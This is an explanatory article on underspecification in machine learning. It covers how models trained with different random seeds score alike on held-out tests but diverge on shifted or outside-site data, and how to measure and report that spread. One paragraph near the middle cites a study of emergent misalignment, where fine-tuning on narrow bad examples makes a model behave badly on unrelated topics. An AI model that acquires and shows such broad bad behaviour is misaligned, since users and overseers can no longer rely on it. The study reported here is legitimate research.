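# Repeated training runs and outside-site testing as checks before an AI model is deployed

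## What is underspecification, and which two checks does it call for?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises diseased eyes, engineers collect photographs of eyes that doctors have graded, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the doctors' grades. The result is a model. Developers usually use a held-out test to estimate how well the model will do on new patients. They set aside a random part of the graded photographs before training, then score the finished model on that part.

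Underspecification, a weakness in this routine, means that the same training procedure can produce many models that score alike on the held-out test but behave differently in use. Two checks address it. Developers can train the model several times and report how much its behaviour varies, and they can test it on data from places or conditions that played no part in its development. Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a finished model on data from elsewhere. Repeated training is harder to arrange for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, because a single run already costs too much to repeat just for a test.

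### Pipelines, runs and seeds

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model: the data, the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and every setting. Each execution of a pipeline is called a training run and yields one model. Two runs of the same pipeline normally yield different models, because the weights start from random values and the examples come up in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called a seed. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same model, or nearly the same, but changing the seed gives a different one. Nobody has a medical or commercial reason to prefer one seed to another.

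The choice can matter even for an ordinary test score. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model for finding the Chagas disease parasite in phone photographs of blood. Its developers trained it from scratch with five seeds, and test accuracy, the share of test cases classified correctly, ranged from 82.6% to 89.5%. The main results come from seed 69, which tied with one other seed for the highest accuracy, but the paper gives the five-run mean, 85.9%, as the figure to expect.

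That kind of spread shows up on the usual test, but *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found spread that does not. The study varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. Neither affected accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data, but both changed how the models performed on data of a different kind, by similar amounts.

### The definition

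The idea in this form goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) published in final form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

Let P be the distribution from which the training cases are randomly drawn, and let R(f) be the average error of a model f on new cases from P. Training aims to produce a model with a low R(f), and the held-out test estimates R(f) from cases not used in training. Let F* be the set of models whose R(f) is so close to the lowest attainable that held-out scores give no reason to choose one over another. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless if they all behave alike wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when they agree on cases from P and disagree on cases from somewhere else.

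Suppose that small bleeds and yellowish deposits always appear together in the training photographs of diseased eyes. A model can then grade equally well from either sign. Depending on the random seed, a training run will produce a model that relies on the bleeds or one that relies on the deposits. All the models get the same score on the held-out photographs, because the two signs appear together there too. But in a clinic whose patients often have bleeds without deposits, the models that rely on bleeds will work, while those that rely on deposits will miss disease.

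D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a clinic wants a model that works with whatever camera the nurse has, but the pipeline enforces only accuracy on held-out photographs. The pipeline may produce a model that also meets the clinic's requirement, but whether it does can depend on the seed, the order of the data or even the hardware, and an apparently sound pipeline gives no assurance either way.

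*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some degree. It measures that degree by how many models can be trained that perform alike on familiar data but differently elsewhere. There is therefore little point in certifying a pipeline as free of underspecification, but it is useful to know whether its models differ in some behaviour that matters for the job.

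### When every run fails alike

Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole they find suspicious. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, studied how these ink marks affect the diagnoses of a melanoma-recognition network, using three image sets of 130 skin lesions each. D'Amour and colleagues use the case as their example of a structural failure, which is another reason some models fail in use. An ink mark records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show. A model trained on marked photographs therefore scores better on the held-out test if it uses the ink. But a model deployed to help doctors form that judgement has to work from photographs taken before the skin is marked.

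Every run of such a pipeline will tend to rely on the ink, because doing so lowers the error. Fifty runs would agree with one another and be wrong in the same way. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, the training data don't determine which features a run relies on, so the failure differs from run to run.

Structural failures and underspecification need different fixes and different checks. A structural failure calls for different training data or a different training objective. With underspecification, the pipeline may already be able to return a good model, and the fix is to add requirements that rule out the others. Repeated training can expose underspecification but is nearly useless for detecting a structural failure, because runs will agree closely whether the pipeline is sound or produces models that rely on ink. Testing on photographs from another clinic can expose the reliance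 on ink, provided that the doctors there do not also draw on the skin.

### Three kinds of stress test

Finding out whether models with equal held-out scores differ requires a stress test, which is any evaluation that measures something other than the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A stratified evaluation divides the test set into groups and scores the model on each one, such as each skin type for a model for skin conditions. A good average can hide a poor result in a small group. A shifted evaluation scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way. For image classifiers, researchers often use ImageNet-C, a version of a standard photograph collection with blur, pixelation and other damage added. A contrastive evaluation tests whether the output changes when the tester alters one irrelevant detail of an input, such as changing "he"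 to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon.

The scheme is still in use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study in prostate cancer, lists the same three kinds and adds a check on whether the estimated risk keeps moving in one direction as a single input rises. A doctor who knows from experience that risk goes up with some measurement has reason to distrust a model whose estimate falls at some point as that measurement increases.

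Stress-testing one model shows only how that model behaves. To learn about the pipeline, D'Amour and colleagues produced sets of models by changing only something with no practical effect on held-out scores, mostly the seed, and gave every model in a set the same stress test. If the stress-test results vary much more than the held-out scores, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour being tested. A narrow spread does not prove that all the models in F* behave alike, because a handful of seeds samples only part of F*.

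### The retinopathy experiment

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness if untreated, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and grade the images. D'Amour and colleagues studied a research pipeline for this task. The pipeline was a precursor of medical products and had been validated only on a random held-out test set. They made ten models by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a smaller dataset, in this case retinal photographs. The models differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers compared them on the standard test set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

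Their measure was the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that cannot separate the two groups scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model used as the paper's worked example, scores 0.91.

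The AUCs of the ten retinopathy models varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test set. This could be partly because the new camera set was smaller, since a few images on which the models disagree affect the AUC more in a set of 287 than in one of 3,712. The researchers tested the difference between the two spreads and found that it was 2.47 times its standard error (z = 2.47). If the true spreads were equal, a difference at least that large in that direction would occur about seven times in a thousand (one-sided p = 0.007).

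The finding is a little less clear than the p-value suggests. When the researchers looked at each familiar camera type separately, the new type showed a wider spread than most of them, but not all. Ten models and one new camera type are also a small basis for a general estimate, but they do show that the seed, which was not chosen for medical reasons, affected how well a screening model performed on new equipment.

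A second difference was in calibration, which the AUC does not measure. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, about one in five has the disease. Two of the ten retinopathy models had matching calibration on the familiar cameras and different calibration on the new one. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so the risk figures can be badly wrong without affecting it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a woman at extreme risk of cancer would get advice against advanced surgery.

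This can matter more to a clinic than the AUC, because clinics act on thresholds. A common rule with ADNEX is to choose advanced surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each needed one. If a miscalibrated model gave an estimate of 10% when the true risk was 20%, the same rule would mean accepting only up to four, and patients with true risks between 10% and 20% would not get the advanced surgery their surgeons intended for them. Similarly, a screening clinic with the new camera would refer different patients depending on which of the two retinopathy models it had received, even though tests on the familiar cameras would have shown no difference between the models.

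### From the experiment to the two checks

The researchers found the variation because they trained models with different seeds and tested them on the new camera. Testing a single model on that camera would have given them one AUC and no sign that another seed would have produced a different one. If they had trained ten models but tested them only on familiar cameras, the models would have looked interchangeable.

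*Predicting is not Understanding* points out that high performance on unfamiliar data can be an accident when the pipeline is underspecified. If a model from a single training run does well at one clinic by accident, that is a poor reason to expect the same at the next.

An outside site is a hospital or organisation that supplied no data for developing the model. The test on an unseen camera type changed one known thing, whereas an outside site can change the equipment, the patients, the staff and the way doctors grade disease all at once. Testing at an outside site is therefore more realistic but harder to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues count testing in a different location, time period or setting as external validation. They contrast it with internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the development data, so a random held-out test of any size is internal validation.

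The 2020 paper introduced the idea, but it is not evidence about current models. It covers image classifiers, skin photographs, language models built on BERT (a Google text model from 2018), kidney injury and genetic risk scores, and it reports substantial variation between seeds in every field where the experiment was run. The paper showed that ordinary pipelines of its day were underspecified and that this could have practical consequences, but its models are several generations behind the systems in use in 2026. Measuring the spread in a present-day system requires testing that system.

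Such tests are still far from routine. Among 69 studies in the review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, only 12 tested a model on data from other institutions, and 58% reported a fixed seed. Fixing a seed lets others reproduce a run, but it doesn't show what a different seed would have produced. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two runs of the same medical imaging pipeline can differ by a statistically significant margin, a significant margin between two single models from different pipelines is weaker evidence than it looks.

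Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, ran into this problem when they applied both checks to software that outlines brain tumours on scans. They compared two systems on 24 held-out patients, 39 patients from a Spanish hospital and 95 from imaging centres in Nigeria. Their main finding, about the outline of the whole tumour, held when they changed the seed. For the tumour core, however, versions of one component that differed only in their seed gave materially different scores, and on the Nigerian scans they could not determine which system was better with any of the seeds they tried.

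## How is spread across training runs measured and reported?

The retinopathy experiment compared ten models from one pipeline on familiar and unfamiliar cameras. Any developer who has the resources to train more than once can make the same comparison. Interpreting the results is harder, because some of the variation in scores comes from the test set and a handful of runs supports weaker conclusions than people tend to expect.

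### The procedure

1. Fix the pipeline, so that only random choices differ between runs.
2. Decide which random choices to vary. The usual ones are the initial weights and the order of the data.
3. Train k models, each with a different seed, and keep them all. A run that turns out badly is a result.
4. Score every model on the same held-out test and the same shifted test sets. Save whether each model got each item right, as well as the totals.
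5. Report the score of every run on every test set, and state which random choices varied.

A model that samples its outputs at random will also score differently each time it is tested, even without retraining, and that variation needs its own error bar.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe measuring the spread between training runs only after they had spent weeks comparing training recipes by their benchmark scores. They were fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. When they repeated one recipe with three seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

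The spread across the same three models was different for other behaviours. All three reasoned in Greek, at similar length (132 to 152 words), but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A spread therefore describes one behaviour on one test, and a developer who cares about several behaviours has to measure the spread of each.

### Which random choices to vary

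In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the spread in results. Their five tasks included image classification, two language tasks and predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, varying only that source.

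Drawing a fresh random sample of the data for training and testing contributed the most variance. Initial weights generally contributed less than half as much, about the same as data order. The limited size of the test sets was enough to explain most of the data effect, so the result doesn't mean that new training data change a model more than a new seed does.

Developers also search for good settings, and the search has random elements too. When Bouthillier and colleagues repeated it 20 times with each of three search methods, it added about as much variance as the initial weights. Most studies search once and reuse the settings in every run, which makes the runs resemble one another. If σ² is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

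σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

More runs shrink the left-hand term, but the right-hand term stays at ρσ². On the task where varying only the initial weights helped most, no number of extra runs gave a better average than two complete repetitions, including the search, would have. Varying everything except the search did much better on most tasks. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred complete repetitions.

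The paper recommends randomising as much as possible, which suits someone estimating how well a method performs on average. Someone checking for underspecification usually keeps the training data fixed, to find out whether those data and the training settings determine the model's behaviour.

### Separating real spread from test noise

Test scores would vary from run to run even if every run produced an equally good model. Two models that would each get 80% of unlimited new cases right will rarely get the same score on a 500-item test, because they make different mistakes and the test will usually include more of the cases that one of them gets wrong.

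The size of this noise follows from the item-by-item results. Let p_i be the share of runs that get item i right. Across runs, the result on that item is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). The test score is the average of n such results. If a mistake on one item says nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of the score is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n. Any variance beyond that arises because mistakes go together: a run that misses one item tends to miss others too, which is what it means for one model to be worse than another. So

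real variance ≈ observed variance − (mean of p_i(1 − p_i))/n.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that multiplying this estimate by n/(n − 1) makes it unbiased, though the factor hardly matters for a test of several hundred items. With few runs, p_i(1 − p_i) is also slightly too small, which multiplying by k/(k − 1) corrects.

In an invented example, ten runs are scored on a 500-item test. Their mean accuracy is 0.80, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.030, and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.08. Noise alone would give a variance of 0.08/500 = 0.00016, or a standard deviation of 0.013. Subtracting this variance from the observed 0.0009 leaves 0.00074, so most of the variation is real, with a standard deviation of about 0.027.

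Nearly all the variation in test scores between random seeds can come from the finite size of the test set. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and scored every model on the 10,000 test images. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but noise from the finite test set alone would give 0.145. The real spread between models was about 0.033 points.

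After the same correction, the real standard deviation among 1,000 models trained on ImageNet was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on shifted data, a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. This pattern is expected from underspecification, and the size of the test set can't explain it because the correction accounts for that.

For tests with only two possible answers, researchers can predict the noise without repeated training. The method relies on a regularity in neural networks: if 30% of runs label an image "cat", about 30% of such images are cats. Suppose a share q of runs give one of the two answers. That answer is right with probability q, so the expected error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance on the item is q(1 − q), which is half the error. The noise variance of the whole score is therefore roughly the error rate divided by 2n,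 where n is the number of test items. With 20% errors on 500 items, this gives a standard deviation of 0.014. Jordan found that the formula closely fitted 511 two-class tasks, but the regularity need not hold on a shifted test set, so the item-by-item calculation is safer there.

### The average run and the next run

Researchers comparing methods use a set of training runs to learn how well the pipeline performs on average, while a hospital about to receive one model wants to learn from those runs how well that model might perform.

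In the example above, the 95% interval for the mean is 0.80 ± 2.26 × 0.030/√10, or 0.78 to 0.82. The multiplier for ten runs is 2.26, larger than the familiar 1.96, because the standard deviation is an estimate. The interval for the next run is 0.80 ± 2.26 × 0.030 × √(1 + 1/10), or 0.73 to 0.87. Both intervals refer to scores on the same 500 items and assume that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

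Adding more training runs narrows only the interval for the mean. With 100 runs and the same standard deviation, that interval would shrink to about 0.794 to 0.806, but the next run could still score anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86.

Papers that compare methods have good reason to report the uncertainty of the mean, and they often write it after a "±" without saying what it measures. The result in the example might appear as 0.80 ± 0.01, where 0.01 is the standard error (the standard deviation divided by √10). If the scores follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of runs will score between 0.79 and 0.81, but a reader who is going to use one model will naturally take this as the range in which its score will fall.

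The ambiguity grows with fewer runs. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) reports a score of 0.445 ± 0.201 over four seeds for how well one of its small Spanish-language cybersecurity models chooses the right software tool. If 0.201 is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.13 to 0.76, and the interval for a fifth run covers every score from 0 to 1. If 0.201 is a standard error, the standard deviation is twice as large.

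The standard deviation is also uncertain. An observed value of 0.030 from ten runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.021 to 0.055. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the standard deviation of 4.4 points across their three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe, more than they had the resources to run, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2.

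### Failures that appear in only some runs

Some failures are either present or absent in a trained model, such as missing one type of tumour altogether. If each run fails with probability r, the chance that ten runs all show no failure is (1 − r)^10, which stays above 5% until r reaches 26%. Ten clean runs therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a pipeline in which one run in four fails. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 clean runs. Three clean runs, a common number in published work, rule out only failure rates above 63%.

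For larger numbers, the rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/k. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply it to pieces of reasoning rather than training runs. None of 1,000 pieces of reasoning from the original model was in Greek, which gives an upper bound of 0.3%. Because all 1,000 came from one model, the bound applies only to that model's answers, and they count as a single clean run when assessing the pipeline.

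Failure rates are also hard to estimate from observed failures. The Greek study interprets its one low score in three runs as a sign that roughly one run in three collapses, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 1% to 91%. If the true rate were one in three, a team that trained three models would see no collapse about 30% of the time.

A standard deviation is a poor summary when runs either work or fail. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of repairs to a model that operates websites, found that on its hardest case about 40% of runs had a success rate near 0.09 and about 60% had one near 0.80. If every run is placed at the centre of its group, the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.35, but no run scores near 0.52. The evidence for two groups is modest, since it comes from ten seeds and the paper's test for more than one peak gives p = 0.07. Even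 so, a reader would learn far more from a plot of the ten results than from "0.52 ± 0.35".

A better summary gives the share of runs that succeed and, separately, how well the successful ones do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) does this for models of different sizes, counting a run as successful if its accuracy exceeds 20%. The most common outcome jumps at a certain size, while the mean across all runs rises more smoothly because a growing share of them succeed. A team that trained one model at each size would probably see the jump and might conclude that the ability had appeared all at once.

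### Resampling seeds and test items together

The intervals so far treat the test items as fixed. A different 500 items would have produced different scores, so a claim about a pipeline has to account for the choice of items as well as the choice of seeds.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) offer a method that accounts for variation across both training runs and test items. They trained BERT from scratch 25 times, each time with a different random seed to set the initial weights and the order of the data, and released all 25 models. Their method, the multi-bootstrap, draws 25 seeds at random from the original 25, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are left out. It separately draws a test set of the original size from the test items, also with replacement, then averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn items. After about a thousand repeats,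 the spread of these averages shows how uncertain the original average is.

Their example is gender bias in how models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly differed between the 25 models, at 62.6% ± 1.2%. But the correlation between a model's gender leanings for 60 occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the seed. The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on text with swapped pronouns. Because each treated model started from one of the originals, they could draw the same seeds for both groups and compare each treated model with its original. The correlation fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

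Next they tested whether training on the swapped text from the very beginning would do better still. These new models had no counterparts among the old ones, so they resampled the two groups of seeds independently. The average correlation was lower, 0.192 against 0.256, but with p = 0.132 the difference could well be due to chance. Resampling only the occupations would have given p = 0.053. Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, making the improvement look clear by ignoring the uncertainty from using only 60 occupations.

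The multi-bootstrap estimates the average over seeds, so a hospital can't use it to predict the result of the next run. It also needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three seeds, resampling with replacement gives only ten different combinations, which is too few to show how results might vary with other seeds.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose measuring the probability that one run of pipeline A beats one run of pipeline B. They estimate it as the share of paired runs that A wins, and compute a confidence interval by resampling the pairs. They prefer A if the interval is entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. In simulations with 50 runs of each pipeline, this rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of worthwhile improvements. Comparing one run of each had a false positive rate of about 10% and missed about 75%.

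### Reporting the best seed

Reporting only the best of several runs overstates the performance to expect from the pipeline. In the invented example, the best of ten runs would score about 0.85 on average, compared with the pipeline's mean of 0.80. For the Chagas parasite classifier, the developers guarded against this by also reporting the five-run mean.

The share of the best run's advantage that would survive on new data depends on how much of the spread is real. In the example, about four-fifths of the variance is real, so the best run would keep about 0.04 of its lead of nearly 0.05. In Jordan's image experiment, the real share was about a twentieth. He split the test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, and the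 best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Choosing the best run makes sense when the differences between runs are real. When a large version of BERT was fine-tuned on a small language task, the real standard deviation across runs was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller version, and the higher-scoring runs were better models. Even then, the published score should come from data that was not used to choose the run. If the pipeline is underspecified, the seed that scores best on the held-out test may do no better than the others at an outside site.

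### What checklists ask and what papers do

Large machine-learning conferences have authors fill in a checklist. On the one for NeurIPS 2024, authors state whether their paper reports error bars, which source of variation the bars capture, and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. Authors may answer no and explain that error bars would have required too much computing. AAAI's reproducibility checklist covers the number of runs behind each result and how the authors set the seeds. Neither checklist requires a minimum number of runs, so a paper can satisfy both with a single run.

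Whether researchers repeat training depends largely on cost. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained 288 small language models from scratch, three for each of 96 artificial languages. The three models for each language differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Three runs are few for any one language, but the study compares features of grammar across languages. A feature with two possible values divides the models into two groups of 144, so much of the variation between repeated runs averages out.

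*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a similar design across 104 fine-tuning combinations to measure emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. It differed in drawing ten answers to each open-ended question instead of training every combination with several seeds, which the paper says would have cost too much. The paper acknowledges that its error estimates cover variation in the evaluation data but miss much of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Patterns that hold across many combinations are less likely to result from an unlucky seed, but a difference between any two combinations could disappear if both were trained again.

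## What has been found when training was repeated?

By 2018, researchers had trained small networks many times on artificial tasks and found that runs with equal test scores could differ widely on unfamiliar cases. In one experiment, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% on the held-out test, but their accuracy on one set of unfamiliar sequences ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The researchers had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data, so it was unclear whether networks trained on ordinary data would differ in the same way.

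The experiments below date from 2019 to 2026. Those from before 2025 used models too small and old to represent today's systems, but they include some of the largest sets of repeated runs.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model has to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

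The 100 models' accuracy on 9,815 held-out pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526.

The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%, so most of the models did worse than chance.

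Test noise can't explain a spread this wide. With a mean of 19% and n test items, the noise variance is at most 0.19 × 0.81/n. Noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only if the test had about five items, and HANS has far more than that for each sentence type.

Accuracy varied much less on other sentence types. HANS has six main categories, and McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results on five of them. In the sixth, the paired sentences share all their words, though not as one unbroken string, and the first does not imply the second. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, but no model scored above 4% on the category's passive sentences. Nearly every model took "the senators were helped by the managers" to imply that the senators helped the managers. A tester could have found that weakness with a single model, but that model's score on swapped subjects and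 objects would have depended on the seed.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues tested whether the weights of one of the same 100 models could be gradually changed into another's without a large rise in error along the way. This sorted the models into two groups, essentially the same as those that did well and badly on the word-overlap pairs. The match is good evidence that the runs had learned different rules. The successful models used grammar, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words.

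### Image classifiers and skin models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* extended this kind of experiment to photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights). The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in the distribution from which the new layer's initial weights were drawn.

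They tested both sets of models on the most severely damaged images in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 mean | ResNet-50 spread | BiT mean | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
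| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 runs would typically be about half a point apart on standard images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. BiT, a larger model trained on more data, was more accurate on every test, but its scores still varied between runs. On images with altered contrast, they varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50's, perhaps because ResNet-50 did so badly there that its runs had little room to differ.

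A model's standard score correlated only weakly with its scores on damaged images, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Doing well on one kind of damage did not reliably predict doing well on another. The correlation between standard and ObjectNet scores was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). Choosing the BiT run with the best standard score would therefore have helped somewhat on ObjectNet, but choosing a ResNet-50 run that way would have helped little or not at all on pixelated images.

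A simulated epidemic in the same paper makes it easier to see how models can fit the data equally well and still disagree. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is

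1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD),

which is 15% when D is 4 and 36% when D is 10. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections from different starting values of D, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

The evidence from skin photographs is much weaker. D'Amour and colleagues made ten models for classifying skin conditions, with different initial weights for the fine-tuning layers. They scored the models separately on patients of different skin types, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from palest to darkest. For some types, accuracy varied more between models than it did overall, but smaller groups of photographs give noisier scores. To check whether group size explained the extra variation, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how much accuracy varied in random groups of the same sizes.

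Variation went beyond noise for type IV (798 photographs, p = 0.03), but not for type II (437 photographs, p = 0.29), type III (2,619, p = 0.54) or type V (109, p = 0.42). Four independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the type IV result is a reason to look again rather than a finding. The type V result offers little reassurance because 109 photographs could reveal only large differences.

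### Fifty pretraining runs

Most of these experiments with language and medical models repeated only the fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, costs far more to repeat. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs for modern text-generating models. The team used five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). They trained each size nine more times, making ten runs per size and fifty in all, including the originals. The seed changed the initial weights and how the training program shuffled and grouped the text.

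The runs were largely stable. Accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and larger models did better on the tasks that any of the models could do. The two exceptions were the 410-million-parameter models trained from seeds 3 and 4, where the training error jumped at certain points and benchmark accuracy suddenly dropped.

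The researchers fitted a statistical model to find out when the two runs went wrong. It assigned every checkpoint to one of five phases, based on measurements of the checkpoint's weights. The stable runs passed through the phases in order. The two outliers entered the third phase too early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier phase. These deviations began long before the runs' accuracy fell. The method has little practical value as a warning system so far, because reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

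There are too few runs to tell whether instability increases with model size. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, compared with none of the 40 smaller models. If two outliers were distributed at random among the fifty runs, both would fall at the same model size 18% of the time. Two outliers in ten runs are also compatible with any true outlier rate from 3% to 56%.

Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 between models trained with different random seeds. On a four-option test where models choose each option equally often, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about five out of eight questions.

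Scores for gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small or poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. They therefore found stability mainly in average accuracy on standard tests, which also varied little in the BERT and ImageNet experiments.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

A benchmark average can hide the fact that a model lacks a particular ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such gaps in Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each. One task showed the model a series of numbers ending in 8 and 9, then repeated the series but stopped after the 8. The model had to supply the 9.

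At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In a given run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

The researchers traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier words influence the next prediction. They took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing so for up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The ability therefore depends on a few patterns that may emerge early, late or never in a given run. The tasks were simple, and the main analysis used a single prompt for each, though checks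 with several prompts agreed. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models behave the same way.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports similar results from hundreds of seeds per model size. The researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did not. Single-layer models were perfect on the lengths used in training but always failed on longer ones. A model thus needs some minimum capacity before any seed can succeed, and just above that minimum the outcome depends on the seed. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them.

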